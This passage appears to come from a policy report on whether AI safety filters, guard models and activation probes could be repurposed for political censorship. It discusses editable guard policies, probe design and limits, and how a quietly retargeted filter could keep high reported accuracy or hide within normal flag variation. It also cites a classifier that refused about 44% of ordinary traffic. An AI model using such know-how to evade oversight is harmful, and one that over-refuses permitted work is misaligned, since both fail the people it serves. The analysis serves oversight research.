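Meanwhile, companies may scan messages under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. The exception lapsed in spring 2026, but member states have since revived it until 2028, with end-to-end encrypted apps exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The Council's presidency has proposed making a version of it permanent. The exception has lasted longer than planned, but so far the scanning it allows is still for child abuse.

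### Filters that stayed narrow

Technology companies have matched uploads against hashes of child-abuse images for well over a decade. Many of the hashes come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit. These lists are the best-known example of a filter that has not been widened to cover political content.

Several features probably help keep the list to its original target. The law defines the material fairly precisely, and possessing it is a crime in most countries, so it is hard to argue that a political cartoon belongs on the list. An organisation outside the technology companies keeps the list. And a hash matches only copies or close variants of a listed image, so the list covers new subjects only if somebody adds entries.

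Parliament's position in the EU talks would write similar limits into law. Companies that search voluntarily could look only for known material listed in a new EU centre's database, and would have to connect to that database first. However, an outside list-keeper is only as trustworthy as it is independent, and Russia's blacklist was kept by the state.

Even when a blocklist is narrow, others may want to use the system built to enforce it. In 2004 the British internet provider BT built a system called Cleanfeed to block child-abuse pages listed by a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation. In 2011 the High Court in London ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The charity's list had not changed, but film studios had noticed that the blocking system existed, and BT could no longer say that blocking was impossible. This case was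 about copyright, but a government could make the same request about political content.

Dividing control of filters among many institutions may also offer some protection. US law ties some federal funding for schools and libraries to filtering, but the OpenNet Initiative notes that institutions can choose among competing products and that librarians can turn the filter off for adults. Netsweeper sells to schools under these rules. The same software is therefore much less dangerous in a library that can replace it than at a national provider whose customers can't switch to another.

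Only some of this carries over to chatbots. A chatbot's answers are mostly new text, so a list of known items would miss nearly all of them. A harm detector has to generalise from examples, and so loses the strongest limit on hash lists, which is that they match only known items. The other features are easier to copy. A filter for chemical weapons can take its definition from a treaty that lists the chemicals, and an outside body could keep the written policy. Neither measure helps much with "extremism" or "misinformation", because their definitions are politically disputed.

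### Why the cases give no rate

Journalists and researchers write about filters that grew into censorship, but rarely about a filter that blocked gambling sites in 2010 and still blocks nothing else. The famous cases will therefore mostly be filters that were widened, even if such widening is rare.

In their Netsweeper research, Dalek and colleagues left out schools and private companies and focused on countries that routinely violate free expression, because they thought abuse was more likely there. Their ten out of ten is therefore not the share of all web filters that end in censorship. Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly warns that the 1,050 cases of suppressed content it reviewed on Meta's platforms are not necessarily representative.

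The record is also biased in the other direction, because it would miss any filter that somebody widened secretly and competently. Green Dam was easy to reverse-engineer, and Meta's employees objected in writing. Some filters that appear to have stayed narrow may have been widened without leaving such evidence.

A case history also cannot show what would have happened without the filter. China was already blocking political websites when it ordered Green Dam, and Yemen's internet provider used another filter before it adopted Netsweeper. In both places the new product may have made censorship cheaper or more thorough without being the reason for it.

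To estimate how often filters' targets are widened, a study would list filters when they are installed and check years later what each one blocks. This looks feasible for national web filters, since Citizen Lab's scans detect installations before anyone knows what they block. The 20 countries that its 2018 study set aside would be a reasonable place to start.

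## Guard models whose rules can be rewritten

Netsweeper's customers chose what to block from a menu of categories. Some developers of harm detectors now let customers write the categories themselves. They do this for ordinary reasons. A bank and a gaming forum, for example, need different rules. The developers' papers and product pages describe how much work it takes to give a detector a new target, but developers have an interest in making the change sound easy, so their test results deserve more weight than their descriptions.

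### From written rules to a new classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", the lists of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues used these lists to generate training examples with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer well but not to refuse. Another model removed any refusals from the examples. The researchers created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also added harmless text from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary requests look like.

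This method doesn't require collecting real cases of misuse. To make a different detector, a developer edits the lists and runs the process again. The same labelled examples can also train other kinds of detector, including linear probes.

Sharma and colleagues tested this flexibility by writing a second constitution. Their later classifiers covered only chemical weapons, a subset of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the first ones covered. The researchers could grade a suspect answer by checking it for technical details that a working recipe would contain, but a censor has no comparable checklist for disloyalty. The experiment shows that a developer can reuse the method, but not how well it would work on political speech.

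Keeping a detector to its target also took effort. The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds, among other changes. That version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A censor who wanted to silence critics without blocking much else would likewise have to specify which political talk was allowed.

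### Guards that read the policy each time

Other developers have removed the retraining step. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the release of two guard models that anyone can download and run. Each takes a policy and a text to classify, and returns a label with its reasoning. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new examples and more training.

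OpenAI's examples of uses for gpt-oss-safeguard are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fakes. OpenAI says developers can apply "any policy", including rules that have nothing to do with safety. It has also begun to distribute policies separately from the models. In March 2026, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offered a set of teen-safety rules written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A ministry could likewise circulate a rule against insulting the president as a prompt for operators to paste in.

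Adding a political rule to the guard's policy might not be enough, though. OpenAI warns that these models are too slow and costly to run on everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then applies its internal version of the guard, called Safety Reasoner, to what they flag. A political rule added only to the guard would catch very little, because a biology classifier would rarely flag a complaint about the president. The censor would also have to expand the first classifier to cover political content, or pay to run the large guard on all traffic.

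OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to rank instructions from whoever hosts the model above those from the developer using it, according to the company's *Technical Report* (2025). This lets a host enforce minimum standards, but also add rules that the developer never wrote. The model's written reasoning might reveal such a rule, but it is not a dependable record, since OpenAI cautions that it can include language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied.

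In OpenGuardrails, a free guard model and platform, the operator sends the settings along with each message. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, list "political" among the categories that an operator can switch on or off, beside sexual content, violence and data leaks. Their example is a creative-writing site that turns political filtering off to protect artistic freedom. The operator can adjust the threshold in the same way. The model gives one score, *z*<sub>safe</sub>, to the word "safe" and another, *z*<sub>unsafe</sub>, to the word "unsafe", and the system converts them into a probability:

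*p*<sub>unsafe</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>safe</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>))

It flags the message if this probability reaches the threshold, which has presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Because the settings are sent with each message, an operator could apply a political filter to users in one province for one afternoon. The model itself would not change, so inspecting it would not reveal the filter.

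Rules in plain language have an advantage for anyone trying to prevent censorship. Zhang, He and colleagues, whose test of these guards is described below, argue that written policies let people inspect a filter's standards. An outsider can read a written rule against mocking the president but can't find such a rule by looking at a model's weights. This helps only if the operator publishes the rules it actually uses and records any changes to them.

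### How well guards follow unfamiliar rules

A guard that accepts any policy may still apply it badly. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group that checks a text or image against each supplied rule. They trained it on the same content under different policies, relabelling the content for each one. In their own test, SingGuard caught 57% of content that was harmless by default but forbidden by a new rule, compared with 38% for a general model of similar size. It still flagged 28% of the content that the supplied policy no longer covered. Its accuracy averaged about 74% across four kinds of case.

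A guard model with fixed categories can be turned into one with editable rules. In *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University retrained Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of harms. They used 10,939 examples to train it to judge whether AI agents had broken rules written by the user. On their own test, the accuracy of the version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rose from 59% to 89%.

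On DynaBench, a test by other researchers, the retrained model scored 72%. The original had caught fewer than 2% of the violations there, presumably because few of them matched its list of harms. The gap between 89% and 72% suggests that the model had partly learned the style of its own training data. Still, retraining on about 11,000 examples was enough to make the guard follow new rules fairly often, when it had mostly ignored them before.

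DynaBench includes rules such as a ban on emojis, which are easier to apply than most safety rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Melbourne and ByteDance, another Chinese technology company, is a more demanding test. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. A guard gets full credit only if it names every rule the conversation breaks and no others. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions that can reverse a judgement, and the hardest restates everything in invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

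| Share of cases with exactly the right set of broken rules | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5, a general OpenAI model, had the best overall average of the ten general models tested. In OpenAI's own test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model labelled a text correctly under every supplied policy 46.3% of the time.

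These scores understate how well the guards would work for a censor. A guard that judged each of 16 rules correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 44% of cases, but a censor who adds one rule needs only that rule to work. None of SafePyramid's ten subject areas is politics, so its results don't measure political filtering directly. The closest guide is its figures for individual rules, which suggest that a guard could enforce a simple political ban fairly well.

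Fairer rules are harder for guard models to enforce because they need exceptions. A rule against incitement, for example, has to exempt quotation, satire and reporting, and gpt-oss-safeguard's score on whole policies fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when the policies contained exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that models often react to a keyword regardless of who is speaking or whether the speaker rejects the idea, so a guard might flag a journalist who quotes a banned slogan to condemn it. A government that wants every mention removed would hardly care, but an operator trying to protect lawful speech would have to check each rule separately, which costs more.

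A censor with time to train a classifier might not use an editable guard. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard working from a written policy. The editable guard's advantage is that its rules can be changed quickly, which matters most when the forbidden subject changes from week to week.

### Political categories that come as standard

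Some guard models already have a political category, so an operator doesn't need to add one. Qwen3Guard, the model that Feng and colleagues retrained, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and "Politically Sensitive Topics".

The definition is much narrower than the name, which suggests a ban on whole subjects. It covers deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The information must be "demonstrably untrue" and risk deceiving the public or harming society. As written, the definition excludes opinion, satire and accurate criticism.

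The guard model's judgements depend on the labels it was trained on. The Qwen Team had several of its own language models label most of the examples by vote, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The combined labels agreed well with human judgement on whether a text was safe. But models biased by censored training text might label an accurate challenge to an official account as false information, and the guard model would learn to do the same. The paper contains no evidence that this happened, but a reasonable published definition is not enough to rule it out.

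SingGuard's default policy is openly broader. Bai and colleagues include political rumours, "subversive political advocacy", incitement to illegal protests, distortion of sensitive historical events, and attacks on political figures, including insults and "malicious caricature". Some of this list, such as threats against officials, would probably pass the Article 19 test, but a state that required filters to block insulting cartoons of its leaders would probably fail it, because the UN committee considers heads of state legitimately open to criticism. An operator can remove these categories by supplying a different policy. Both companies work under Chinese content rules, which may explain why they included politics. A foreign operator who downloads either model also gets the political category.

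### Changing the boundary without changing the rules

Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. Strict mode treats this content as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe, so an operator can block much more borderline speech by changing one setting.

The two modes also show how much a test score depends on where the test's labellers drew the line between safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team reports F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were correct. On the English prompts in a test called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, which were labelled to a different standard, the same model scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

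A developer can also move the line during training. The Qwen Team started with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and then doubled the safe ones. The resulting model was more permissive, and passed some borderline items that it had previously flagged. The team made use of this effect to find controversial content. It trained pairs of models on different mixtures and applied the middle label wherever a pair disagreed. (The paper later describes the stricter model as the one given extra safe examples, which contradicts the first finding and is probably a slip.)

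A provider could therefore make a guard harsher without rewriting a rule or changing a label. Someone who checked the policy and the labels would find nothing wrong. But the experiment changed the overall mix of examples, so it doesn't show whether adding unsafe examples in one category, such as politics, would make the guard harsher on that category alone.

### A stricter copy of Qwen3Guard

Alibaba published Qwen3Guard under a licence that allows modification, so anyone can retrain it. One user of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, retrained the smallest version, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The *VirbiusGuard* page on Hugging Face describes the result in Chinese. The user, apparently a hobbyist, mainly wanted a filter for AI agents that would catch more jailbreaks and more misuse of tools.

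The maker also changed the political category. VirbiusGuard keeps the name "Politically Sensitive Topics", but its training labels treat any mention of politics or religion as a violation, even a neutral one. A question about when a parliament was founded is safe under Alibaba's definition but a violation under VirbiusGuard's. The page discloses this and says that anyone who wants a looser filter must relabel the training data and retrain.

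The retraining required few resources by the standards of the field. A "teacher" model labelled the examples, and the maker trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The compressed model is a file of about 484 megabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

According to the page, the maker tested both models on 500 items, 463 labeled "unsafe" and 37 labeled "safe". The original caught 82.9% of the unsafe items, and VirbiusGuard caught 99.4%. Both models wrongly flagged 6 of the 37 safe items, a false-alarm rate of 16.2%. These figures alone would suggest that VirbiusGuard catches more harm without bothering innocent users more often.

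The maker labelled the test by the same strict rule, so the false-alarm rate didn't rise. If VirbiusGuard flags a neutral question about an election, that counts as a correct detection. The original model is marked as missing the same question when it follows its own policy and lets it through. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come only from the change of rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 463 "unsafe" items were neutral questions about politics and that VirbiusGuard flagged all of them. Alibaba's definition would count those 40 as safe, raising the number of safe items to 77. VirbiusGuard would have wrongly flagged 46 of the 77, so the same answers from the same model would give a false-alarm rate of about 60%. The published rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 37 safe items. The true rate under the strict rule could plausibly be anywhere from about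 8% to 31%.

An accuracy score measures how often a detector agrees with a set of labels, so it cannot be used to tell whether someone has changed what the labels mean. A provider could retarget its detector, relabel its test set to match, and truthfully report high accuracy. Detecting the change would require testing the detector on examples labelled independently under the original published policy.

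VirbiusGuard matters because one person with modest equipment turned a filter for political falsehoods into a filter for politics, and kept the category's name. Nothing connects the model to a government, so it is not evidence of state censorship, and Hugging Face recorded six downloads in a month. Its maker may well have wanted to keep a customer-service bot away from politics, as many businesses do.

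### How many extra flags a political rule would produce

A guard model's test scores may not reveal that a censor has given it a new target, but the number of flags it raises in daily use might. That depends on how much the censor tries to block, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages in a day. Of these, 100 are dangerous and 20,000 criticise the government, including 200 about one particular protest. The detector catches 90% of whatever it targets and wrongly flags 0.05% of everything else. If it targets only dangerous messages, it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 500 of the other 999,900, so it flags about 590 messages in total.

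| What the detector targets | Dangerous messages caught | Political messages caught | Other messages flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages only | 90 | – | 500 | 590 |
| Danger and all criticism of the government | 90 | 18,000 | 490 | 18,580 |
| Danger and one protest | 90 | 180 | 500 | 770 |

A ban on all criticism would multiply the number of flags by more than 30. Staff would notice the jump at once, and many users would complain. A ban on discussing the protest would block nine out of ten messages on the subject but add only 180 flags, raising the share of all messages flagged from 0.059% to 0.077%.

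That increase could pass as ordinary variation. Chance alone wouldn't explain it if nothing else changed, but real traffic does change, for instance when a new jailbreak spreads or a chemistry exam approaches. A slight rise in the detector's false-alarm rate, from 0.05% to 0.068%, would also produce 770 flags. About 500 of the original 590 flags were already mistakes, so a reviewer who found a few harmless messages about a protest would have little reason to be surprised.

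The figures assume that the detector recognises protest messages as reliably as dangerous ones, but no developer document cited here reports a test of this. They also cover a single day's total. Someone who could read the flagged messages and sort them by subject would notice 180 about the same protest, but outsiders can't do that if the company publishes only its overall refusal rate.

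## What experiments show about harm and politics inside the model

A censor can retarget a guard model by rewriting its policy, but a linear probe consists of weights learned from labelled examples, so it can't be retargeted that way. A probe trained on questions about nerve agents may already flag questions about a banned protest if the underlying model produces similar activations for both. Otherwise, the censor has to train another probe.

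### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a fresh list of activations for each token, often several thousand numbers long. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activations at one word also reflect the text before it. A linear probe converts them into a probability that the text is harmful:

*p* = sigmoid(*W* · *a* + *b*)

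Here *a* is the list of activations, *W* is the list of learned weights, *W* · *a* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the probe gives high probabilities to the examples labelled harmful and low ones to the rest.

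The probe produces a new score at every token, and a single odd token could trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens before applying the sigmoid. If one token scores 8 and its fifteen neighbours score −2 each, the odd token alone would give a probability above 0.99, but the average is about −1.4, which gives 0.2. In live use they replaced the 16-token window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

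Training also focused on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a dangerous answer may open with a harmless paragraph. Without this adjustment, training would push the probe to flag that paragraph too.

The resulting probe stopped jailbreaks nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The researchers trained it on another classifier's scores, which worked about as well as the labels they had generated from their written policy. A provider with a guard model for political speech could presumably train a political probe the same way, without paying anyone to label examples.

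### What probes cost in production

A probe reuses the model's activations, so the only extra computation is the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the amount for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 46 layers. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

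Their finished system runs a probe on every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a classifier. The system's final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It used over 40 times less compute than their baseline, which ran a classifier on everything. The probe accounts for roughly an eightfold reduction. Two-stage screening and more efficient models and software, all introduced earlier, account for the rest.

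Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini, its chatbot, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their best probes made about as few errors as a full language model judging the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts where the probe was uncertain to the language model led to fewer errors than either method alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using the language model for every prompt. The error bars on this comparison are wide.

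Probes need very little arithmetic, but running them still takes some hardware. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a very large model from Reflection AI. With 64 people using Beam at once, running the probe on the same chips as the model cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five chips instead of four.

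*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* estimates that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model classifiers, which makes it feasible to monitor every conversation on a large service. A probe could therefore be the low-compute first filter that a censor would need in front of one of OpenAI's slower editable guards.

The censor would also need access to the model's activations. The model's provider has this access, and so does anyone with enough computers to run an open model. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in a single overnight run.

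### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

Frank tested whether models represent political sensitivity internally, using nine open models from four Chinese developers and Microsoft. The main set of prompts contained 24 questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and COVID. Frank paired each question with a similar one on another topic and trained probes to tell the two sets apart. In all nine models, the probes classified every question correctly at every layer tested.

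Probes trained to separate food from technology also scored 100%, as did probes trained on shuffled labels, which marked questions as sensitive at random.

A perfect score on Frank's 48 training questions is not evidence of what the model represents, because there are too few questions for the number of dimensions. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can always separate three dots coloured red or blue, as long as they aren't all in a row. With four dots, it sometimes can't. Each extra dimension allows one more dot. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, has 4,096 activations per layer, so a flat boundary in that space can split about 4,000 questions in almost any way.

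A better test is to train probes on all but one subject and test them on the one held back. Frank did this for each of the six subjects. Across eight models, average accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100%. When Frank shuffled the labels, accuracy on held-back questions fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

This result would interest a censor because it suggests that a probe can recognise a forbidden subject that was missing from its training examples, so nobody would have to write out a complete list. But all six subjects had been sensitive for years, and the models' own training data probably included a good deal about their censorship. That data would include nothing about a slogan coined last week, so a probe might not recognise it.

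The percentages are also less precise than they look. Hong Kong and COVID each had only one sensitive question and one control, so a probe could score only 0, 50 or 100% on either topic. Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results. When accuracy was averaged over a band of middle layers fixed in advance, it stayed within 6 points of the best-layer figure for six models but dropped to 78.8% for Zhipu's GLM-4 and 83.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4.

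A probe could also have scored highly just by recognising China, if most of the controls, which avoided the party's sensitive topics, had nothing to do with the country. Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), offers some evidence against this simple explanation, because in Qwen3-8B the same keyword produced different scores depending on how the question framed it.

### Whether the two signals overlap

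To compare political sensitivity with harm, Frank calculated a direction for each. The political direction is the model's average activations on sensitive questions minus its average activations on the controls. The harm direction comes from the same subtraction for 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, on subjects such as hacking, fraud, violence and drugs. Frank measured the overlap between the two directions as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

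| Layers | Qwen | DeepSeek | Phi | Yi | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

Suppose a harm probe's weights point exactly along the harm direction, and making a question politically sensitive shifts the model's activations along the political direction. The harm score then rises by 5% as much as it would for an equally large shift along the harm direction if the cosine between the two directions is 0.05, and by 93% as much if it is 0.93. Under these simplified assumptions, political sensitivity would have little effect on a harm probe's score in four of the five models.

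Chance would also produce an overlap near zero, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The four models may lack any link between harm and politics without their developers having tried to keep the two apart.

GLM is the exception, and Frank suggests that Zhipu may have reused safety detection for some political topics. But the overlap depended heavily on the prompts. When Frank calculated the political direction from a broader set of questions on eight subjects, the overlap in the early layers fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero.

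The 0.93 is also an unreliable estimate. Frank found that directions calculated from few examples can be badly wrong. Yi's overlap was 0.83 with 8 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank therefore recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for the harm direction, but the political direction was calculated from 24. Repeatedly resampling those 24 pairs barely changed the political direction in most layers of Qwen3-8B, but changed it considerably in GLM-4. A harm probe on a model like GLM might still catch some political questions without retraining, but one unstable measurement is weak evidence for that.

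Frank's broader set paired each question on a Chinese subject with one on a Western subject in the same tone, such as an accusatory question about Tiananmen with an accusatory question about the Kent State shootings. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they share, including the anger, so the political direction represents the forbidden subject but not the tone. This leaves a gap that matters for censorship, because tone may be what makes a harm probe react to a furious attack on a president. A harm probe could ignore calm questions about Tiananmen and still flag a good deal of heated political speech.

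A single average direction is also a crude summary of a concept. Harm may occupy several directions, but a cosine compares only one harm direction with one political direction. When Frank altered activations directly, the results suggested that the harm and political signals interact somewhere later in the model, even in Qwen3-8B, where the two directions barely overlap. The nine main models have between 3.8 and 9.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a model such as Beam, and there are no comparable measurements here for the models behind the leading chatbots.

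### Detecting politics without acting on it

Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, shows that a model can detect a political subject without censoring it. Frank's probes could identify sensitive questions from its activations, but the model refused none of them in English and about 6% in Chinese. Frank concludes that training never connected detection to refusal. The evidence is weaker than for the other models, because Frank left Yi out of the main results over problems with its data. A low refusal rate also doesn't rule out slanted answers, which Frank found had replaced refusals in newer Qwen models.

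The result fits the Financial Times report about Yi-large, in which a refusal replaced an answer the model had already written. If Yi models seldom refuse political questions themselves, a company that needs refusals has to add them outside the model. This connection is only plausible, because the two models are different.

Frank's follow-up supports the same point with four other models. Probes detected political sensitivity in all of them with at least 93.8% accuracy on held-out subjects, although one model answered mostly with propaganda and another mostly with accurate facts. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is there for someone to use, and is no evidence that the model censors anything.

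Some models respond to political prompts in a way they don't respond to harmful ones. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied three models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave the models 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones, and recorded how often each model skipped its reasoning.

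The three models skipped their reasoning on 60–75% of the politically sensitive prompts but on only 2–5% of the harmful ones, about the same rate as for harmless prompts. All three also refused more sensitive prompts than harmful ones. The largest refused 44% of the sensitive prompts and 26% of the harmful ones. If these models treated politics as one more kind of harm, the harmful prompts should have triggered the same behaviour far more often.

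The choice of prompts somewhat exaggerates the difference. In one of the two sources of sensitive prompts, the prompts were selected because an earlier Qwen model refused them, and the three models Cyberey and Evans tested were also built on Qwen. But selection can't easily explain why the models so rarely skipped reasoning on harmful prompts. Many of those prompts were also serious enough to make the larger models refuse, and the models usually reasoned before refusing.

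Cyberey and Evans found some overlap inside the model too. They derived a direction from the skipped reasoning in the mid-sized model and measured how far each prompt's activations lay along it. Sensitive prompts scored highest on average, followed by harmful prompts and then harmless ones. The political response seems largely but not wholly separate from the response to harm.

### What harm probes actually learn

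A harm probe may not reliably recognise harm outside the material it was trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models, using standard collections of harmful and harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two collections they had not been trained on.

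Wang and colleagues then replaced only the dangerous part of harmful requests, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for instance. The probes still flagged most of the rewritten requests, and 92% in the worst case. Most of these false alarms disappeared when the researchers rephrased the harmless requests in a different style. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes had learned the phrasing and vocabulary of harmful requests more than the harm itself.

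Long inputs can cause similar failures. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests. When they tested it on requests placed among very long stretches of computer code, it missed 99% of them. The probe they chose for further tests, which examines short windows of text separately, missed 3% after training on the same short prompts. A different design can therefore fix some of these failures.

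Newer evidence is more favourable to probes. *Latent Safety Probes (2026)* reports an AUROC of at least 0.75 for probes tested on kinds of harm missing from their training. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes had apparently learned more than vocabulary, since replacing words with synonyms barely changed the results, and in most comparisons the probes did at least 10 points better than a method based only on which words appeared.

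The two sets of findings can both be true, because Wang and colleagues counted how many requests scored above a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC measures only the ranking. A probe may rank an unfamiliar harm above harmless text but score both too low to flag. Lowering the threshold would then catch more of the new harm, but it would also flag many more harmless messages. With an AUROC of 0.75, the probe ranks a harmless item above a harmful one about a quarter of the time, so it would be a poor filter on its own.

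*The Entanglement Wall (2026)* says that probes detect risk but don't judge context. It cites research in which probes and guard models often picked up broad signs of a violation but failed to apply a supplied rule to the specific case. A harm probe is therefore likely to flag political writing inconsistently. It might flag a speech that calls a tax "an attack on the poor" but pass a polite essay arguing that the president should resign, so it would be little help to a government that wanted the essay blocked.

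### What a censor would have to train

A provider could easily use the same method to build a political probe, replacing the harmful examples with political ones and keeping the formula, the averaging and the software that acts on the score. A finished harm probe is much less useful to a censor, because its weights come from one set of examples and may not work even for other kinds of harm. Alfano and colleagues write that extending their approach beyond cyber misuse will require suitable training data, a clear policy and separate tests for each kind of harm.

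The work needed to build a political probe depends on how many mistakes the censor will accept. Frank's 48 questions were enough to train a rough one. Alfano and colleagues used over a million labelled passages, and accuracy was still improving as they added more. Language models produced all the labels by answering a fixed set of questions about the cyber policy, so a political probe of similar quality might need a lot of computing but few human annotators. The hard part would probably be writing clear questions about what counts as disloyal.

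A censor has little reason to modify the harm probe, because a second probe takes almost as little compute to run as the first. Training a political probe to run beside it would be simpler and more accurate, and would not affect chemical-weapons detection.

However, a political probe would be tied to one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates? (2026)* notes that such monitors depend on how a particular version of a model arranges its activations, so an update may make them unreliable. The problem is worse between different models. The cosine similarity between Qwen3-8B's political direction and GLM-4's was 0.004, so a probe built for one would be useless on the other. A ministry therefore could not send every company the same probe, as it could a written rule. It would have to send labelled examples and rely on each company to train its own probe.

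None of these experiments directly tested whether a harm probe already in use would flag political speech. A provider could test this with little effort by running its probe on a varied set of lawful political messages, both calm and angry, and comparing the flags with those on equally angry messages about football.

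## China's rules and the filters running under them

Chinese law already requires providers of public chatbots to screen for political speech. The same rules cover pornography, discrimination and privacy, so political content is officially one safety risk among others.

### The 2023 measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

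Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". A single clause prohibits inciting subversion, harming the nation's image, undermining national unity and social stability, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information". The rest of the article covers discrimination, intellectual property, health, reputation and privacy.

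A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, retrain the model to correct the problem, and report to the authorities. If it finds people using the service for illegal activities, it must act against them, for instance by suspending their access, keep the records, and report the activity. The measures forbid providers to pass on users' data illegally, but this is weak protection because the law requires these reports, so a harm detector's logs can reach the authorities legally.

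Parts of this list, such as the ban on promoting terrorism, could probably pass the Article 19 test in the international covenant. The ban on harming the nation's image almost certainly could not, because a country's image is not among the covenant's listed aims and the phrase is too vague for people to know what to avoid. Outsiders can use the test to assess China's rules, but China has not accepted it as a duty, because it has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

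### Thirty-one risks on one list

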